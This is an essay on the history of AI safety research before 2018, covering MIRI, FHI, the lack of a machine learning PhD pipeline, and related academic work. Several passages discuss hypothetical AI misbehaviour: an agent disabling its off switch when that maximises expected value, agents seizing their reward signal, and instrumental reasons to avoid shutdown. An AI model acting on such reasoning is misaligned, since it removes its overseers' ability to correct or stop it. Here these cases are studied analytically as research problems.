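# AI safety research outside computer science departments and its missing PhD pipeline before 2018

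## What a doctoral programme gives a research field

AI safety is research on how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Its modern form began outside computer science. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an independent nonprofit, in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005. Until about 2016, these two institutes did most of the work directly addressing the risks of advanced AI. Neither trained PhD students in machine learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer.

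Neither MIRI nor FHI sat in a computer science department. MIRI was outside universities, but FHI belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy until the institute closed in 2024, so this early work was not all done "outside universities", as people sometimes describe it. *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an overview by the field's largest philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving (then called Open Philanthropy), grouped the two as "relatively small nonprofit/academic institutes". A philosophy faculty has doctoral students, but it trains them in philosophy.

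From about 2012, deep learning (machine learning with many-layered neural networks) became the dominant method in AI. The field most concerned with the risks of advanced AI therefore had almost no students learning to build the systems that were starting to look advanced. The same funder's May 2016 essay, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*, described machine learning as a substantial and growing field that mostly did not focus on reducing these risks.

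David Krueger, now a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, told Canadian parliamentarians that he learned about deep learning in 2012 from Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures. He said he already feared that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction, and he went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping the experts had good reasons not to worry. Instead, he said, "nobody was really thinking about it", and for most of his time in the field researchers feared for their careers if they raised the subject. In *Diary of a doomer*, he recalls that deep learning was a fringe interest when he began his master's degree in 2013, and that talk of AI takeover was far more so. This is one person's memory, but Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* also quotes Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, comparing academics' distrust of the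 safety community to the suspicion one feels towards a religious recruiter.

### What the student gets

A PhD in computing is an apprenticeship. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025), a study of American departments, describes several years of work under one faculty adviser, whose relationship with the student strongly affects whether the student finishes. In many departments, professors also decide whom to admit to their laboratories, and they take only students they can fund and whose interests match their own. At the University of Washington, the professors in each research area interview a short list of applicants, who go forward only if the whole group approves and at least one member will argue for admission. A student who wanted to write a thesis on the risks of advanced AI needed a professor who shared that interest and would support their admission,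 or else had to get in on another topic and switch later.

Adam Gleave, who took his PhD at Berkeley and founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, explains the adviser's role in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, written with Ortega and McGowan. They concentrate on one skill, coming up with research ideas and telling the good ones from the bad. Testing an idea by experiment can easily take six months, but an experienced mentor can often say within minutes whether it looks promising, and why. A student who brings one idea a week therefore hears about twenty-six judgements in the time a lone researcher needs to test one idea. Those judgements are predictions and may be wrong, which is why Gleave emphasises who the mentor is and tells students to learn to predict the judgements of other professors and senior students as well.

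Almost all large American research universities support their computing PhD students financially, but according to the National Academies an offer commonly promises three or four years of funding, while the median doctorate in computer and information science took seven years from the start of graduate school in 2023. Teaching, fellowships and the adviser's grants have to cover the difference. Most students live on research assistantships, which are funded by grants written for particular purposes. Gleave thinks that a student with a hands-off adviser has three to five years to work on pretty much anything. Both accounts can be true, since a student on a personal fellowship has a freedom that a student on a defence contract does not. For AI safety before 2015, the difficulty was finding grants. Coefficient Giving's *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* dates the funder's start in the area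 to that year and reports that few other philanthropists were then involved.

Computing power was not yet a serious obstacle. Training a leading model now takes more than 100,000 specialised processors, but according to Transformer, a handful was enough to train a language model less than a decade ago. A university laboratory could easily afford that many. A doctoral student in 2014 or 2015 could run experiments close to the front of the field if somebody nearby knew how to make the training work.

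Doctoral students also have to publish through peer review, so they learn to write the conference papers that other machine learning researchers read. This influences what they choose to study. A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, who admitted to having little data, thought that a serious AI conference would accept a paper only if it showed that something works or used theory to explain something already observed. If that is roughly right, doctoral students in safety would have felt a steady pull towards experiments, whatever their own preferences.

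Students finish the programme with a PhD, which tenure-track posts require. Gleave's impression is that most heads of research at AI companies also have one. Most graduates do not become professors. Among new American computing PhDs with definite jobs in 2013, about 69 per cent were going to industry and 24 per cent to academic posts, according to the National Academies.

### How a field reproduces itself

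Some graduates do stay, and they take students of their own. Roy, Velasco and Edwards (2024), in *Competition for engineering tenure-track faculty positions in the United States*, measured this with a number borrowed from epidemiology. For a disease, the basic reproductive number is the average number of people whom one patient infects. For a professor it is the number of PhD graduates produced over a career:

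R₀ = (PhD graduates in a year ÷ tenured and tenure-track faculty) × 20

The 20 is an assumed career length in years. R₀ averaged 8.1 across American engineering from 2006 to 2021. If the number of faculty posts stays constant, a graduate's chance of getting one is 1 ÷ R₀, or about 12 per cent. Computer science is close to the average. Roy and colleagues' figures for departments inside engineering schools work out at seven to eight graduates per professor. A newer survey by the Computing Research Association found that the median North American programme awarded about 0.45 doctorates per tenure-track professor in 2025, which would make nine over twenty years.

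Roy and colleagues were warning students about their job prospects, but the same number is good news for a research field. One graduate in eight replaces the supervisor, and the other seven take the subject into companies and government laboratories. A new subject can also gain professors by winning posts that would otherwise have gone to older subjects. But this growth requires existing supervisors, because a field without them produces no doctoral graduates.

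The National Academies conclude that computing departments already have more than enough qualified applicants and would admit more if they had the money and faculty to train them, so persuading more students to care about AI safety would not have fixed its missing PhD pipeline. Supervisors are scarce and concentrated in the most prestigious departments. By one estimate cited in the report, the most prestigious fifth of American computing programmes had about half of all grant-funded graduate students in 2017. One interested professor in such a department could have done more for AI safety than many interested undergraduates.

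### Doing without

A field with no students of its own can hire people trained in other fields or let people train themselves, but it has to pay them from donations and find its own places to publish. AI safety did all of this, and years later Transformer described the result as a parallel system of training, funding and self-publishing that was quick but cut off from outside criticism. The isolation shows in Krueger's 2023 list of the reasons non-academic safety researchers gave him for not submitting to machine learning conferences, which included "We don't know how to write ML papers."

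Some people doubt that the field lost much. *The role of academia in AI Safety*, a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, traced the preference for independent centres to an early belief that universities were not ready for the subject, and argued that safety now needed the mentors and the pressure for concrete results that universities provide. Several commenters disagreed. One thought researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made a disproportionate share of the progress in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what computations a neural network performs. He expected any given person to get more done at a nonprofit than as a graduate student. Another objected that the need to publish would push students towards small problems in existing systems and away from the core difficulty.

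The interpretability example shows that a company can stand in for a university, since OpenAI and Anthropic gave their researchers salaries, senior colleagues and computers, which is most of what a department provides. It is weaker evidence about a small nonprofit in 2013 or someone working alone. Gleave thinks that lacking a mentor matters least where experiments give quick answers and most where they do not. If so, researchers in a field short of mentors should have found theory harder to do well and had some reason to prefer quick experiments. But they mostly did theory, which suggests that they either lacked the practical skill to run experiments or did not think them worth running.

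### The empirical turn

From about 2016, in what is called the empirical turn, safety research shifted from arguments and theorems to experiments on learned systems, whose behaviour comes from training. The difference is easiest to see when both methods address the same worry, for instance that an AI system might stop people from switching it off.

A theorist can work out from a few assumptions, without building a system, when an ideal agent would have a reason to disable its off switch. Suppose the agent values finishing its task at 1 and being switched off first at 0. People will press the switch with probability *p*, and disabling it lowers the value of the outcome by *c*. Leaving the switch alone has an expected value of 1 − *p* and disabling it has a value of 1 − *c*, so the agent disables the switch whenever *c* is smaller than *p*. If *p* is 0.1 and *c* is 0.01, leaving the switch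 alone is worth 0.90 and disabling it is worth 0.99.

An experimenter asks what a trained system does. She might use reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, to teach an agent a task in a simulated room with an off switch. She then counts how often the agent disables the switch and checks whether this behaviour persists when she changes the room's layout or the training method. Her answer could differ from the theorist's, because training may not produce an agent that maximises anything so simple. It could also be worthless, because an agent that never touches the switch may be safe or may have learned too little to find it. Telling these apart takes practice in training such systems. Gleave and colleagues likewise say that leading theoretical work requires stronger mathematics, while leading experiments requires competent programming and machine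 learning engineering. Machine learning PhD students routinely learn these experimental skills.

Even with skilled researchers, an experiment on today's systems is worth running only if future dangerous systems will resemble them. Open Philanthropy stated this assumption when it introduced a list of research topics, asking what would go wrong if powerful AI were built with the methods in most common use. A commenter on *The role of academia in AI Safety* rejected the assumption and saw little use in work on current models, because they expected general AI to be quite different from current machine learning. A researcher with that view would not have run the experiment in the simulated room even with a dozen capable students.

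### Two claims about the missing pipeline

A PhD pipeline is the supply of trained researchers that a field gets from supervisors, funded doctoral places and the jobs that follow. The claim that early AI safety lacked one can mean two things, and each requires different evidence.

A missing PhD pipeline can mean that there was no safety-specific pipeline, with doctoral places in which a supervisor guided a thesis on the risks of advanced AI. In principle, one can check this by counting supervisors, places and theses. It can also mean that safety had no access to the general machine learning pipeline, which is doctoral training in machine learning on any subject, whose graduates may later move to safety. That pipeline existed. American universities awarded around 2,500 computing doctorates in 2013 by the National Academies' count, though only some of those were in machine learning. It is unclear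 whether any of these people would have come to work on safety, and whether the safety institutes had the money, standing and kind of problems to attract them. The best evidence is the training of the people who wrote the first experimental safety papers. If they were ordinary machine learning PhDs who had changed subject, the general pipeline was usable without a safety-specific one, and something other than a lack of safety supervisors had kept people from using it earlier.

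The remedies also differ in speed, because an institute can hire an existing graduate within months, while a new doctoral place takes years to produce one. The new place also produces a safety researcher only if the supervisor cares about the subject. One commenter on the 2022 forum essay suspected that a university given an endowed chair in AI safety would continue the research it had already planned and add the term to its press releases.

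Gleave says an ordinary PhD is excellent at teaching someone to get a project to work and to predict how it will turn out, but does very little to teach them to judge whether the result matters for safety, unless other people in the programme care about that question. So without a safety-specific pipeline, people would probably have been able to run experiments but had nobody to help them choose which ones. Krueger describes a similar position in Montreal, where he had the general training and was worried about safety, but had found nobody else who was thinking about it.

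## 2000 to 2012: a nonprofit and a philosophy institute

### The Singularity Institute

MIRI was called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence until January 2013. Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins, and the three meant to build an AI themselves. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its tax forms up to 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Yudkowsky used "Friendly" to describe a system whose goals would stay good for people while it rewrote its own code.

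The institute's early projects included software. In 2001 it began work on Flare, a programming language for AI, which it cancelled two years later. In 2007 it appointed the AI researcher Ben Goertzel as director of research, and in 2008 it backed his OpenCog, an open-source attempt at a general-purpose AI. Google's summer program for student programmers supported eleven interns on the project, and Goertzel kept working on it at the institute until 2010. The institute therefore did not start out with the preference for pure theory that its staff firmly defended by 2011, although none of this early work was deep learning.

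Private donors paid for the work. The technology investor Peter Thiel matched gifts of up to $100,000 over the winter of 2005 to 2006, and *SIAI Fundraising*, an outsider's reading of the tax filings, found that he and a few other large donors had supplied most of the revenue. The sums were small. When the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed the staff that February, Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 a year, the president Michael Vassar $60,000, the chief operating officer about $50,000, and Anna Salamon, who recruited visiting fellows, $36,000. In 2009 the institute discovered that a former contractor had apparently stolen $118,803, about half the total of those four salaries.

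The Singularity Institute put little weight on formal training. Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* mentions that Yudkowsky never attended college. Luke Muehlhauser arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser (2011) presented this as a virtue, since the institute put people where they were most useful without making them wait their turn. "We don't need you to have a Ph.D.", he told potential recruits. Critics had complained so often about the lack of a PhD on the staff that Yudkowsky wrote about whether this was their real objection.

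The closest thing to a training programme was the visiting fellowship, which began in June 2009. Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009) described the first summer, when fifteen readers of LessWrong, the discussion site Yudkowsky had started that February, gathered in a house in Santa Clara with a list of projects. An advertisement, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute* (2010), offered stays of a week to three months and promised to cover flights, room and board. The staff told GiveWell that the programme cost about $15,000 a month and that some fellows also received $1,500 a month.

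A software developer from Sweden replied to Salamon's call that he had spent five weeks there during a break from his job, with the smartest and most dedicated people he had ever met. He had worked on the website for the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, and on a tool for assigning probabilities to future events. Fellows may well have learned a lot, but they did not have time to learn experimental research, because even the longest fellowship was only about half as long as one of Gleave's six-month tests.

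### Research by conversation

Most of the institute's research took place on LessWrong, on mailing lists and in person. Muehlhauser gave the example of decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. Yudkowsky posted some open problems, readers proposed solutions and improved on one another's, and the work continued through a workshop and a mailing list. Muehlhauser compared this to the Polymath Project of 2009, in which the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog. After 37 days, 27 people had written 800 comments and Gowers was confident that they had solved the problem.

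The comparison is generous to the institute. Gowers and at least one of his contributors had won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, and the participants produced a proof. The institute, by Muehlhauser's estimate, had finished the ideas for 30 to 40 papers that nobody had written up. Still, these conversations gave people quick verdicts on their ideas, which is what Gleave values most in a doctoral adviser. They were probably less useful for machine learning, because there is little sign that the people giving the verdicts had run machine learning experiments.

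Muehlhauser's list of open problems included how an agent could make the best decisions when it can edit its own source code, including the code that makes the decisions. Another was how to give an AI preferences about the outside world instead of about a reward signal. If a system cares only about the signal, its best plan may be to seize control of whatever produces it and ignore the task. Muehlhauser regarded these as problems in mathematics, computer science and philosophy. When a reader asked whether his institute would do experimental AI research, he said that it would be a diversion for now. He left open doing experiments later, or paying someone else to do them, if they became more important than the theory and the institute had the money.

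His underlying reason concerned the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which an AI repeatedly improves itself. "We can't try an intelligence explosion and see how it turns out", he said, so people had to reason their way to the right predictions beforehand. This view was more natural in December 2011 than it may seem now, because deep learning was not yet the dominant method and the systems of the day could not redesign themselves in any way that would have tested the theory. But his argument rules out only experiments with an intelligence explosion itself. A researcher can still train a small agent, watch whether it learns to exploit a faulty reward signal, and try remedies.

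### The Future of Humanity Institute

FHI began as a three-year project, initially funded by James Martin through the Oxford school named after him. Sandberg, one of the institute's own researchers, recalls in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years. Its first major project was on the ethics of human enhancement and had European Union funding. AI was one of several risks that interested the members, and Yudkowsky spoke at their 2008 conference on global catastrophes, but AI was not yet a core part of their academic research.

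Oxford gave the institute academic standing but also restricted what it did. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on its appointment panels, so it had to hire people whose work would make sense to them. Staff sometimes took on less relevant research to bring in money and fit in with their surroundings. One FHI member complained at the time that without unrestricted funding they had to pursue academic grants, and that donors might then hold the less relevant work against them. Sandberg counts 40 journal papers, 43 articles and book chapters, and five books between November 2005 and July 2007, though he concedes that a fair amount of this may have served the grants more than the mission.

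By Sandberg's figures, 60 per cent of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016 came from the Martin School, 20 per cent from the insurer Amlin and 20 per cent from private donors. The amounts he lists total a little over £4 million, roughly £400,000 a year. Amlin's £0.9 million paid for research on whether insurers were all exposed to the same errors because they shared the same catastrophe models, a subject Sandberg calls useful but not a natural fit. His breakdown omits the European enhancement grant and the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk. Still, it shows that private donors, who were the most likely to fund unfashionable work on AI, supplied only a small part of the budget for most of this period.

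AI became a main subject at FHI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence* (2014). A study group discussed the drafts. In January 2011 FHI held its first conference explicitly about AI, where Demis Hassabis of the new company DeepMind spoke. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012 as technical AI safety researchers.

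The "technical" work here involved philosophical argument rather than training neural networks. In 2013 Armstrong published a defence of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, in the journal *Analysis and Metaphysics*. The usual argument starts from the idea that skill at finding plans is separate from what the plans are for. A machine that can work out how to cure a disease could use the same skill to spread one, so making it more intelligent does not by itself make it kinder. Bostrom paired this with instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would have the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Because these claims are about possible minds, no experiment on the systems of 2012 could have settled them. FHI's empirical work on AI in these years included surveys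 asking experts when they expected machines to reach human level.

The thin evidence bothered people who built AI systems. Sandberg says that some of them doubted there was any real science in AI safety, and that FHI members responded, apparently towards 2016, by regularly taking part in and publishing at AI conferences.

### The argument over academic journals

In March 2011, before joining the Singularity Institute's staff, Muehlhauser urged it to try to publish like FHI. He gave four reasons, which he repeated in his December Q&A. Some donors would take the institute more seriously, and it would look more credible in general. Short papers with proper references would save its staff from answering the same questions repeatedly. Papers in the common academic style would also help other capable researchers understand the problems and perhaps work on them.

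He changed his mind within weeks. In April 2011 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area, met the staff and posted *Reasons for SIAI to not publish in mainstream journals*. He argued that Yudkowsky's essays and Bostrom's preprints (papers put online before a journal prints them) had reached more readers and had more effect on a website than they would have in a journal. Journal articles took a lot of time, money and expertise. Authors had to meet journals' requirements and faced reviewers who were biased or disliked novelty, which in practice limited what they could say. It was easier, he wrote, to collaborate with and influence established academics who had already met those requirements, as the researcher Carl Shulman was doing.

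In December, Muehlhauser, now director, added that publication took four months to two years, and that most of an author's work was making adjustments after the important ideas were on paper. Academics seeking tenure had to accept this, but he saw no reason why people trying to solve hard problems quickly should.

Several readers of the April post were unconvinced. One pointed out that Bostrom's preprints had presumably later appeared in journals, so their success was no argument against submitting them. Another thought that detailed criticism from reviewers usually turns a fairly good paper into a really good one. The same reader wrote that reviewers also keep authors honest about earlier work, which matters most to academics who don't know the area well enough to check for themselves. Others brought up Grigori Perelman, who posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online without submitting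 it to a journal. But Perelman was already a respected mathematician, and other mathematicians could check his proof line by line, advantages that an unknown institute with an informal argument about future machines did not have.

One reader said he had just read a Rutgers philosophy dissertation that named John Stuart Mill, John Rawls and Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* as its three inspirations. The last is a long document that the institute had published on its website in 2001. So a doctoral student could find self-published work and build on it. But this student was in philosophy, and one case gives little idea of how many others never came across the work or dismissed it.

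The sharpest criticism came in the replies to the December Q&A. One reader asked where the progress was if the institute was concentrating on the most important problems. He had seen a draft of Yudkowsky's decision theory and a series of thoughtful blog posts, and thought that the discipline of writing for a journal would improve both. Muehlhauser agreed, and said that publishing too little research was plausibly the real reason many people rejected the institute. Another reader expected the institute to keep its best results secret because they might help someone build a dangerous AI. That would leave it unable to show funders and researchers the work that might persuade them. Muehlhauser answered that quite a lot of the research could be done in the open.

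By June 2012 he had disowned both of his 2011 posts and was defending papers against another sceptic. He still did not think research on friendly AI got done in papers. He wanted them because busy scientists use peer review to decide what to read, and because papers had brought in people whom blog posts had not. He named two, Nick Beckstead and Jason Matheny, who had become interested in existential risk through "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 article by Bostrom in the philosophy journal *Utilitas*. Beckstead went on to work for Open Philanthropy, which later listed him and Daniel Dewey, formerly of FHI, among the three people whose judgements its explanation of a grant to MIRI mainly reflected.

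Both sides were mostly thinking of journals in philosophy, cognitive science and risk analysis. Machine learning researchers publish mainly at annual conferences, which usually decide on a paper within a few months, so Muehlhauser's complaint about delay would have been weaker there. His complaint about reviewers might have been stronger, since reviewers at a conference on learning algorithms had little reason in 2011 to accept an essay on superintelligence. Acceptance would have required experiments or theorems about learning, but the institute had decided against doing experiments and had few people equipped to prove such theorems.

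### Why neither institute could produce a machine learning PhD

Only a university or another institution with the legal power to award degrees can grant a PhD. The Singularity Institute was a charity with a handful of employees, so it could not enrol or examine doctoral students. Its staff could at most have advised a student informally or alongside a professor.

Oxford awarded doctorates in machine learning, but FHI was outside the departments that supervised them. The university admits doctoral students through its faculties and departments, and someone writing a thesis on machine learning would normally have needed a supervisor in computer science, engineering or statistics. FHI could not realistically have hired such a supervisor, since Sandberg calls it "nearly impossible" to arrange a senior appointment for someone whose home discipline lay in another faculty. He also says the university's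 insistence on conventional credentials kept FHI from hiring people without an academic background, which would presumably have ruled out Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser.

The institute's employment contracts would have made doctoral supervision awkward in any case. FHI hired people for two or three years and offered an extension to perhaps 30 per cent of them, so a doctoral student who started under a new researcher would quite likely have lost that supervisor before finishing. Sandberg defends FHI's choice of short contracts as the only way to take a chance on unusual people at a university whose rules made it practically impossible to dismiss anyone.

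His account of Oxford should be discounted somewhat. He wrote it in 2024, as the faculty was closing the institute after years of friction, and he says it is not unbiased. He also admits that FHI put too little effort into university politics, so a more diplomatic institute might have faced lower barriers in some cases. Still, the appointment panels, the faculty boundary and the shortage of unrestricted money were real constraints.

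The Singularity Institute imposed more of its limits on itself. It could not award degrees and was never rich, but nobody forced it to treat experiments as a diversion or leave dozens of papers unwritten. A lack of money does not fully explain why it did not support doctoral students elsewhere. Its visiting fellows cost about $180,000 a year if the programme ran at the same rate all year, which would probably have paid for two or three doctoral students in computing, including fees. When a supporter asked what the institute would do with $10 million or $100 million, Muehlhauser's best guess was that it would make its case to the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and philosophers, and hire those it convinced. He did not mention students or professorships. This was one answer in a video meant to attract supporters, but it fits the urgency in the rest of what he said, since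 a doctorate takes years.

Either institute would still have needed a willing professor to place a student in a machine learning group. FHI at least had possible partners nearby. Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher in Oxford's engineering department, worked with the economist Carl Frey on a sister programme that started in 2011. They estimated that 47 per cent of jobs might be at risk from automation. So Oxford's divisions did not stop people from working together on AI across departments. FHI could have avoided its hiring problem altogether by offering scholarships to students in other departments, but it did not set these up until 2018.

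Until then, FHI relied on others to continue its work. Sandberg describes its habit of taking up a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, and handing the topic to others once it had matured. For AI safety, those others would have to include computer scientists with students of their own. One of them, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, gave the keynote at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that FHI hosted in September 2013.

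## Before 2018: university research that bore on safety under other names

Russell had worked on a problem that matters for AI safety long before he spoke at FHI's conference. In 2000 he and Andrew Ng, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, on how to infer what an agent wants from its behavior. A system meant to serve human goals has to learn what they are, and this is one way to do it. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) used the paper as one of eleven influential works from which they traced the safety literature in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of mostly peer-reviewed research.

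The paper is an example of adjacent academic work, meaning university research that is useful for safety but done for other reasons. If there was enough of it, AI safety may have had a PhD pipeline in computer science departments all along, which people in the field did not recognise.

### Subjects a student could already choose

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that earns a given reward. The basic difficulty is that more than one reward always fits the same behaviour. Suppose someone always picks tea when coffee and water are also on offer. An observer who assumes that people choose what they like best learns only that this person values tea at least as much as either alternative. Values of 1 for tea and 0 for the others fit the evidence, but so do 100 for tea, 99 for coffee and −50 for water.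 Zero for all three also fits, because someone indifferent between the drinks has no reason to choose differently. The same is true of long sequences of actions, since a reward of zero everywhere makes every possible behaviour optimal.

Researchers therefore have to add assumptions, for instance that the person would lose a lot by choosing otherwise. A wrong assumption may go unnoticed for a long time. A robot that had learned either of the non-zero sets of values would serve tea. When the tea ran out, a robot with one set would serve water as readily as coffee, while a robot with the other would go to great lengths to avoid serving water.

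Safe reinforcement learning limits the harm an agent may do. A common method is the constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises its expected reward while keeping expected harm within a limit. For example, a delivery robot might have a fast route worth 10, with a 4 per cent chance of hitting someone, and a slow, safe route worth 6. If its owner will accept a 1 per cent chance of a collision, the best policy is to choose the fast route at random a quarter of the time, which earns 7 on average. The owner cannot reliably get this policy by fining the robot for collisions. With a fine below 100 the robot always takes the fast route, with a fine above 100 it always takes the slow one, and at exactly 100 it has no preference.

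This calculation assumes that the robot already knows how dangerous each route is. A learning agent usually has to find out. In the doctoral thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) observed that the algorithms of the time learned about bad states only by visiting them. This is workable in a video game, where a program can play again after losing, but a robot that drives off a cliff may be too damaged to continue.

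Verification means trying to prove that a system behaves acceptably for every input in some range, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tries. Engineers verified hardware and ordinary software before anyone applied the method to neural networks. In a simple network with two units, one unit might output the input if it is positive and zero otherwise, while the other outputs the size of the input if it is negative and zero otherwise, and the network adds the two. For inputs between −1 and 1, neither unit can output more than 1, so adding their limits gives an upper bound of 2. Checking positive and negative inputs separately proves that the maximum is actually 1, because the units are never active together. But every further unit can double the number of cases, and a hundred units allow more than 10³⁰ combinations of active and inactive units. Exact proofs for large networks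 therefore quickly require too much computation, and faster methods may fail to prove things that are true.

A doctoral student could work on any of these subjects without a supervisor who worried about superintelligence. According to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, earlier research on training safer agents mostly responded to technical and computational difficulties in reinforcement learning, and only more recent studies tried to align a machine's rewards with human goals. General machine learning PhD programs therefore included students whose thesis topics were close to safety, even if few would have described their work that way.

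### Marcus Hutter's students

At the Australian National University in Canberra, some doctoral students were thinking about advanced AI explicitly. Their supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had introduced AIXI in 2000, a mathematical description of an ideal reinforcement learning agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI considers every computable world it might be in and gives more weight to worlds that a shorter program can describe. It scores each policy, or rule for choosing actions, by adding up over all these worlds:

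value of a policy = Σ (weight of the world × expected reward of the policy in that world)

AIXI follows the policy with the highest value and adjusts the weights as observations come in. No real computer can run it, but Hutter's students could prove theorems about it.

Hutter had earlier supervised Shane Legg (2008), who wrote his thesis on such questions at the University of Lugano in Switzerland before co-founding DeepMind. The two defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many different environments, and proposed a measure of it that used the same kind of weighting.

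Much of Jan Leike's thesis, submitted in November 2016, shows that AIXI can go badly wrong if its initial weights are unlucky. Suppose an agent can earn at most 1 per step and is following a routine that earns 0.3. It starts out 99 per cent sure that any departure from the routine will bring zero reward forever, and assigns a 1 per cent chance to a world in which departing would earn 1 per step. Departing then has an expected value of 0.01 per step, so the agent keeps to its routine. While it does, the two worlds look the same, so it never sees evidence that would change its beliefs. Leike called such a starting point a dogmatic prior and proved that one can keep a Bayesian agent like AIXI on a bad policy for as long as the policy earns some reward. The choice of weights is also a problem for Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, because an agent's score depends on it.

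Leike also had a positive result about a method called Thompson sampling. The agent draws one possible world at random, with the odds set by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. In the example, each draw has a 1 per cent chance of getting the agent to leave its routine and discover the truth. Leike proved that in the long run such an agent does about as well as the best policy available to it. But this means the best policy still available, so the theorem also holds for an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap. To show that the agent's total losses grow slowly relative to its running time, Leike had to assume that it can recover from its mistakes, which is a strong assumption for someone worried about irreversible accidents.

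In his concluding chapter, he gave the risk of human extinction as a reason for the work. He argued that because nobody knew how human-level AI would be built, a theory of it should assume as little as possible. He described the thesis as "theoretical by nature" and compared it to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on computer chess. Shannon's full method needed far more computation than any machine could supply, but it contained the main idea behind the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

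Leike was well aware of deep learning. His introduction describes DeepMind's deep Q-network, which reached 75 per cent of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 Atari games, and he acknowledged that neural networks easily outperformed practical approximations of AIXI. He also had a supportive supervisor and scholarships that, he wrote, let him follow his interests without financial worries. He is the one clear case of a doctoral student in computing who had these advantages and cared about extinction risk, and he chose theory. This is some evidence against the idea that safety researchers needed only supervisors and funded places to start doing experiments.

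Tom Everitt, a fellow student, put safety in the title of his thesis, *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (Everitt, 2019). The ProQuest dissertation database dates it to 2019, though people also cite it as a 2018 work. A biography from his student days, Lifeboat Foundation's *Tom Everitt, MSc*, gives AI safety as his speciality and lists papers on two problems from Muehlhauser's 2011 list: agents that modify themselves and agents that seize their own reward signal, which researchers call wireheading. By May 2018 the group was also helping others get into the subject. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collected references on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it still called an "emerging field".

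The group had personal and financial connections to the institutes. MIRI supported research workshops that Leike ran, and both MIRI and FHI helped pay for his travel. He thanked several fellow students, including Daniel Filan and Buck Shlegeris, for encouraging him to read more of LessWrong. Online writing was evidently reaching a few people in computer science. This supports Muehlhauser's side of the argument over journals, although these students already had a supervisor interested in general AI.

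Canberra therefore had something close to a small safety-specific pipeline before 2016, which trained people in the supervisor's methods. In 2017, seventeen years after Hutter introduced AIXI, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter wrote in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that researchers had proved many theorems about AIXI and related agents but had done no empirical work on them. By then Leike was at FHI, and he soon contributed to some of the first experimental safety papers.

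### How much was adjacent work worth?

Canberra was one group, and the case for an unrecognised pipeline depends more on the size of academic AI as a whole. In 2020 Gavin Leech, then a PhD student, tried to estimate how much academic AI contributed to safety in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*. He wrote the essay for effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Many of them had chosen AI safety because so few people seemed to work on it. Leech thought the usual counts left out academics whose research helped with safety even though that wasn't its purpose.

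He estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. To find the part of their work relevant to long-term safety, he used four quantities:

- C, the share of AI work that aims to make systems more capable
- S, the share that aims at short-term safety
- CS, the share of capabilities work that also helps short-term safety
- SL, the share of short-term safety work that also helps long-term safety

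The relevant share of all academic AI is then

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

Leech said that his inputs were guesses and told readers to substitute their own. For illustration, if C is 80 per cent, S 5 per cent, CS 2 per cent and SL 10 per cent, capabilities research contributes 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.1, or 0.16 per cent, and short-term safety research contributes 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.5 per cent. The total is 0.66 per cent, or about 594 researchers in a field of 90,000.

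Leech then assumed that adjacent work is 80 per cent less effective than work aimed directly at the problem, which leaves the equivalent of about 119 direct researchers. He compared this with a review of the safety research published in 2019 that covered about 110 people, most of them in or near effective altruism. On these illustrative numbers, academics doing adjacent work contributed about as much as the direct researchers. Leech concluded that the academic contribution was at least of the same order. His academic estimate excluded university centres such as FHI and CHAI, which he counted as direct work.

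The result depends heavily on SL, because both terms contain it. If SL is 1 per cent instead of 10, the estimate falls from 119 researchers to 12. People disagree about how much short-term safety work helps with long-term safety, so the formula mainly helps locate their disagreement and does little to settle it.

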